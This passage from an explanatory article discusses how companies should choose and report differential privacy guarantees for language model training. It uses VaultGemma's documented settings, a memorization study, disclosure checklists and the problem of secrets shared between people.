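The entropy rule tempts companies to choose large values of ε, because a long enough random code is safe at almost any ε. Ponomareva and colleagues collect experiments that seem to support this choice. Training with ε = 320 reduced the success of extraction from a language model by a factor of 15 in one experiment, and even an ε of a billion noticeably reduced memorization in another. They attribute these results to the enormous number of possible answers, which the cap also depends on, and to the attackers' limited knowledge of the data. They conclude that a small ε is necessary against an attacker who knows all the other records and asks only whether one particular record was present.

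Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculate that for Gaussian noise, ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to Gaussian DP with μ = 2. At that level, a membership test with a 10% false-positive rate can detect up to 76% of members, and an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no attribute can raise it to as much as 98%. The chance of guessing a four-digit code is at most 4.3%, and for a random nine-digit number it is at most about three in 100,000.

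The example run has a milder form of the same weakness. At σ = 1, the six-digit code comfortably meets its target, but a fact that appears in two tickets and has a 50% baseline has a cap of about 80%. A company that uses the code to justify its ε should therefore not claim that the result protects information about its customers' health, finances or family circumstances.

Ponomareva and colleagues sort guarantees into three tiers: ε up to 1 is strong, ε up to 10 is reasonable, and ε above 10 needs other evidence, such as audits or the removal of sensitive text. The tiers assume that the unit of privacy is a user, or an example if each user contributes only one. The example run's ε = 2.1 covers one ticket, so it does not belong in the second tier if customers write five times each.

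### How VaultGemma states its guarantee

Google's VaultGemma is a useful model for reporting because its documentation gives nearly everything needed to check the guarantee. The technical report, *VaultGemma*, lists these settings:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens, after sampling and packing |
| Neighbouring datasets | one sequence replaced by a blank |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
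| Noise multiplier and steps | 0.614 and 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Batches | truncated Poisson sampling, with padding below 2% of the batch |
| Accountant | full distribution of the privacy loss |

VaultGemma's σ is well below that of the example run, yet its guarantee for one record is much stronger, with nearly the same ε at a δ about 10,000 times smaller. The reason is the size of its training data, which had 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences if the final mixture was the same size. Each sequence then had about a 4-in-100,000 chance of entering a given batch and was used about four times in the whole run. With those figures the Gaussian formula would give an ε of roughly 0.3 instead of 2.0, so it can be badly wrong when σ is low and δ is tiny. By the same estimate, δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, whereas Ponomareva and colleagues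 recommend a value far below that. The larger δ probably has little practical effect, because DP-SGD does not expose whole records with probability δ.

According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will in general be able to supply it. The announcement adds that user-level privacy would be a better choice where the data map clearly to users. The privacy guarantee also came with lower accuracy. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of trivia questions in the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

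Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested whether VaultGemma memorizes repeated text, a possibility its guarantee leaves open. Google's own test, which found no memorization, drew about a million samples evenly across its collections, and most of those probably occurred once. Diwan and colleagues instead chose 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases with one try and 9.8% with five. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without privacy on a similar recipe, reproduced 10.9% with one try.

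These results do not contradict the guarantee. One completed passage was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which has 80 random bits. If only five training sequences had contained that hash, the generic conversion would have limited the chance of completing it to about four in ten million, so the hash was probably in considerably more than five. If 13 or more sequences contained it, the conversion gives no limit. Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 short prompts asking for contact details, and two replies matched real people. They acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, because nobody outside Google can check the training data.

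Other deployments use different privacy units. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, Google's Gboard keyboard used a Spanish next-word prediction model with ε = 8.9, where the unit was everything on one person's device. This ε is more than four times VaultGemma's, but the guarantee covers all of a user's repetitions on that device.

### What a report should disclose

Ponomareva and colleagues ask for much more than ε and δ. Their list can be applied to the company's model as follows:

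- **Setting:** who holds the raw data and must be trusted to add the noise. Here that is the company.
- **Data uses covered:** whether the guarantee includes only the final training run or also the runs that selected the learning rate and other settings. If engineers tried ten settings on the private tickets and kept the best, the accounting for one run is incomplete.
- **Output covered:** here, all 1,000 noisy updates, although the company releases only the final model.
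- **Unit and neighbouring datasets:** one ticket, added or removed.
- **Accounting:** the type of accountant, the resulting ε and δ, and whether its assumptions hold. If the loader shuffled the tickets while the accountant assumed Poisson sampling, the company should say so and also publish the guarantee without amplification, which is ε ≈ 19 for the example run.
- **Verification:** open code for the noise and the accounting, where possible.

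Gomez and colleagues propose replacing the single (ε, δ) pair with μ, computed as a safe upper bound by a numerical accountant. Models that use different values of δ can be compared by μ but not by ε alone. They show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They also find that one μ describes DP-SGD almost completely when σ is at least 2 and T is at least 400. The example run has σ = 1, so this finding doesn't cover it. Their criterion for a good fit also allows an error of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the baseline chance of guessing a six-digit code. A company worried about rare secrets should publish the cap at each named κ and copy count alongside μ.

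*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranges the factors to check in a pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, a claim buyers have had no consistent way to assess.

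There is still no standard format for disclosure. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 specialists about what a privacy label, similar to a nutrition label, should contain. The specialists agreed that ε, δ and the privacy unit were vital, but had limited agreement on normal ranges for some parameters. Even specialists misread incomplete statements. In one case, a confusing description of the privacy unit led researchers to believe that a data release was less private than it was, and the team behind it had to publish a clarification.

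### Secrets without a clear owner

Every step of the procedure depends on the first, and *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) argues that there is no good way to carry out that step for ordinary text. Differential privacy assumes that a secret is contained in a record with clear boundaries, but people share secrets in conversation, and others repeat them. In the paper's example, Alice tells Bob something private. Deleting her messages leaves Bob's reply, which mentions the secret. Deleting the whole conversation leaves another one, in which Bob tells a third person. Alice took no part in that conversation, so a guarantee for everything she wrote doesn't cover it.

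Their other examples vary in who owns the secret and who may know it. One employee sends a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance, although she has no connection with the company. More than a hundred employees share one company credit card. Whether a disclosure does harm also depends on context. A crisis counsellor, for example, may pass on a caller's words to prevent danger but not otherwise. Brown and colleagues conclude that neither differential privacy nor removing sensitive text can meet people's expectations of privacy, and that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant to be public.

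For the company, that advice would rule out fine-tuning on support tickets altogether. The objection is strongest for secrets in prose. Nobody can count the tickets that hint at a customer's divorce or know how well a neighbour could have guessed it, so both k and κ are missing and the procedure can't be used. Recovery codes are easier to handle because the company issued them, can search for most copies and knows exactly how hard they are to guess. The company still has to assume a number of copies, but it can test that assumption by sampling tickets.

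Kulynych and colleagues (2025) accept part of the objection. They note that a person's details can appear in many documents in different forms, so for models trained on internet text a single document is often the only practical unit. The bound then describes the risk to a document, not to a person. A company that follows the procedure can fairly publish a cap on the risk for its recovery codes, along with the assumed number of copies, but it has no comparable figure for what its customers wrote about each other.
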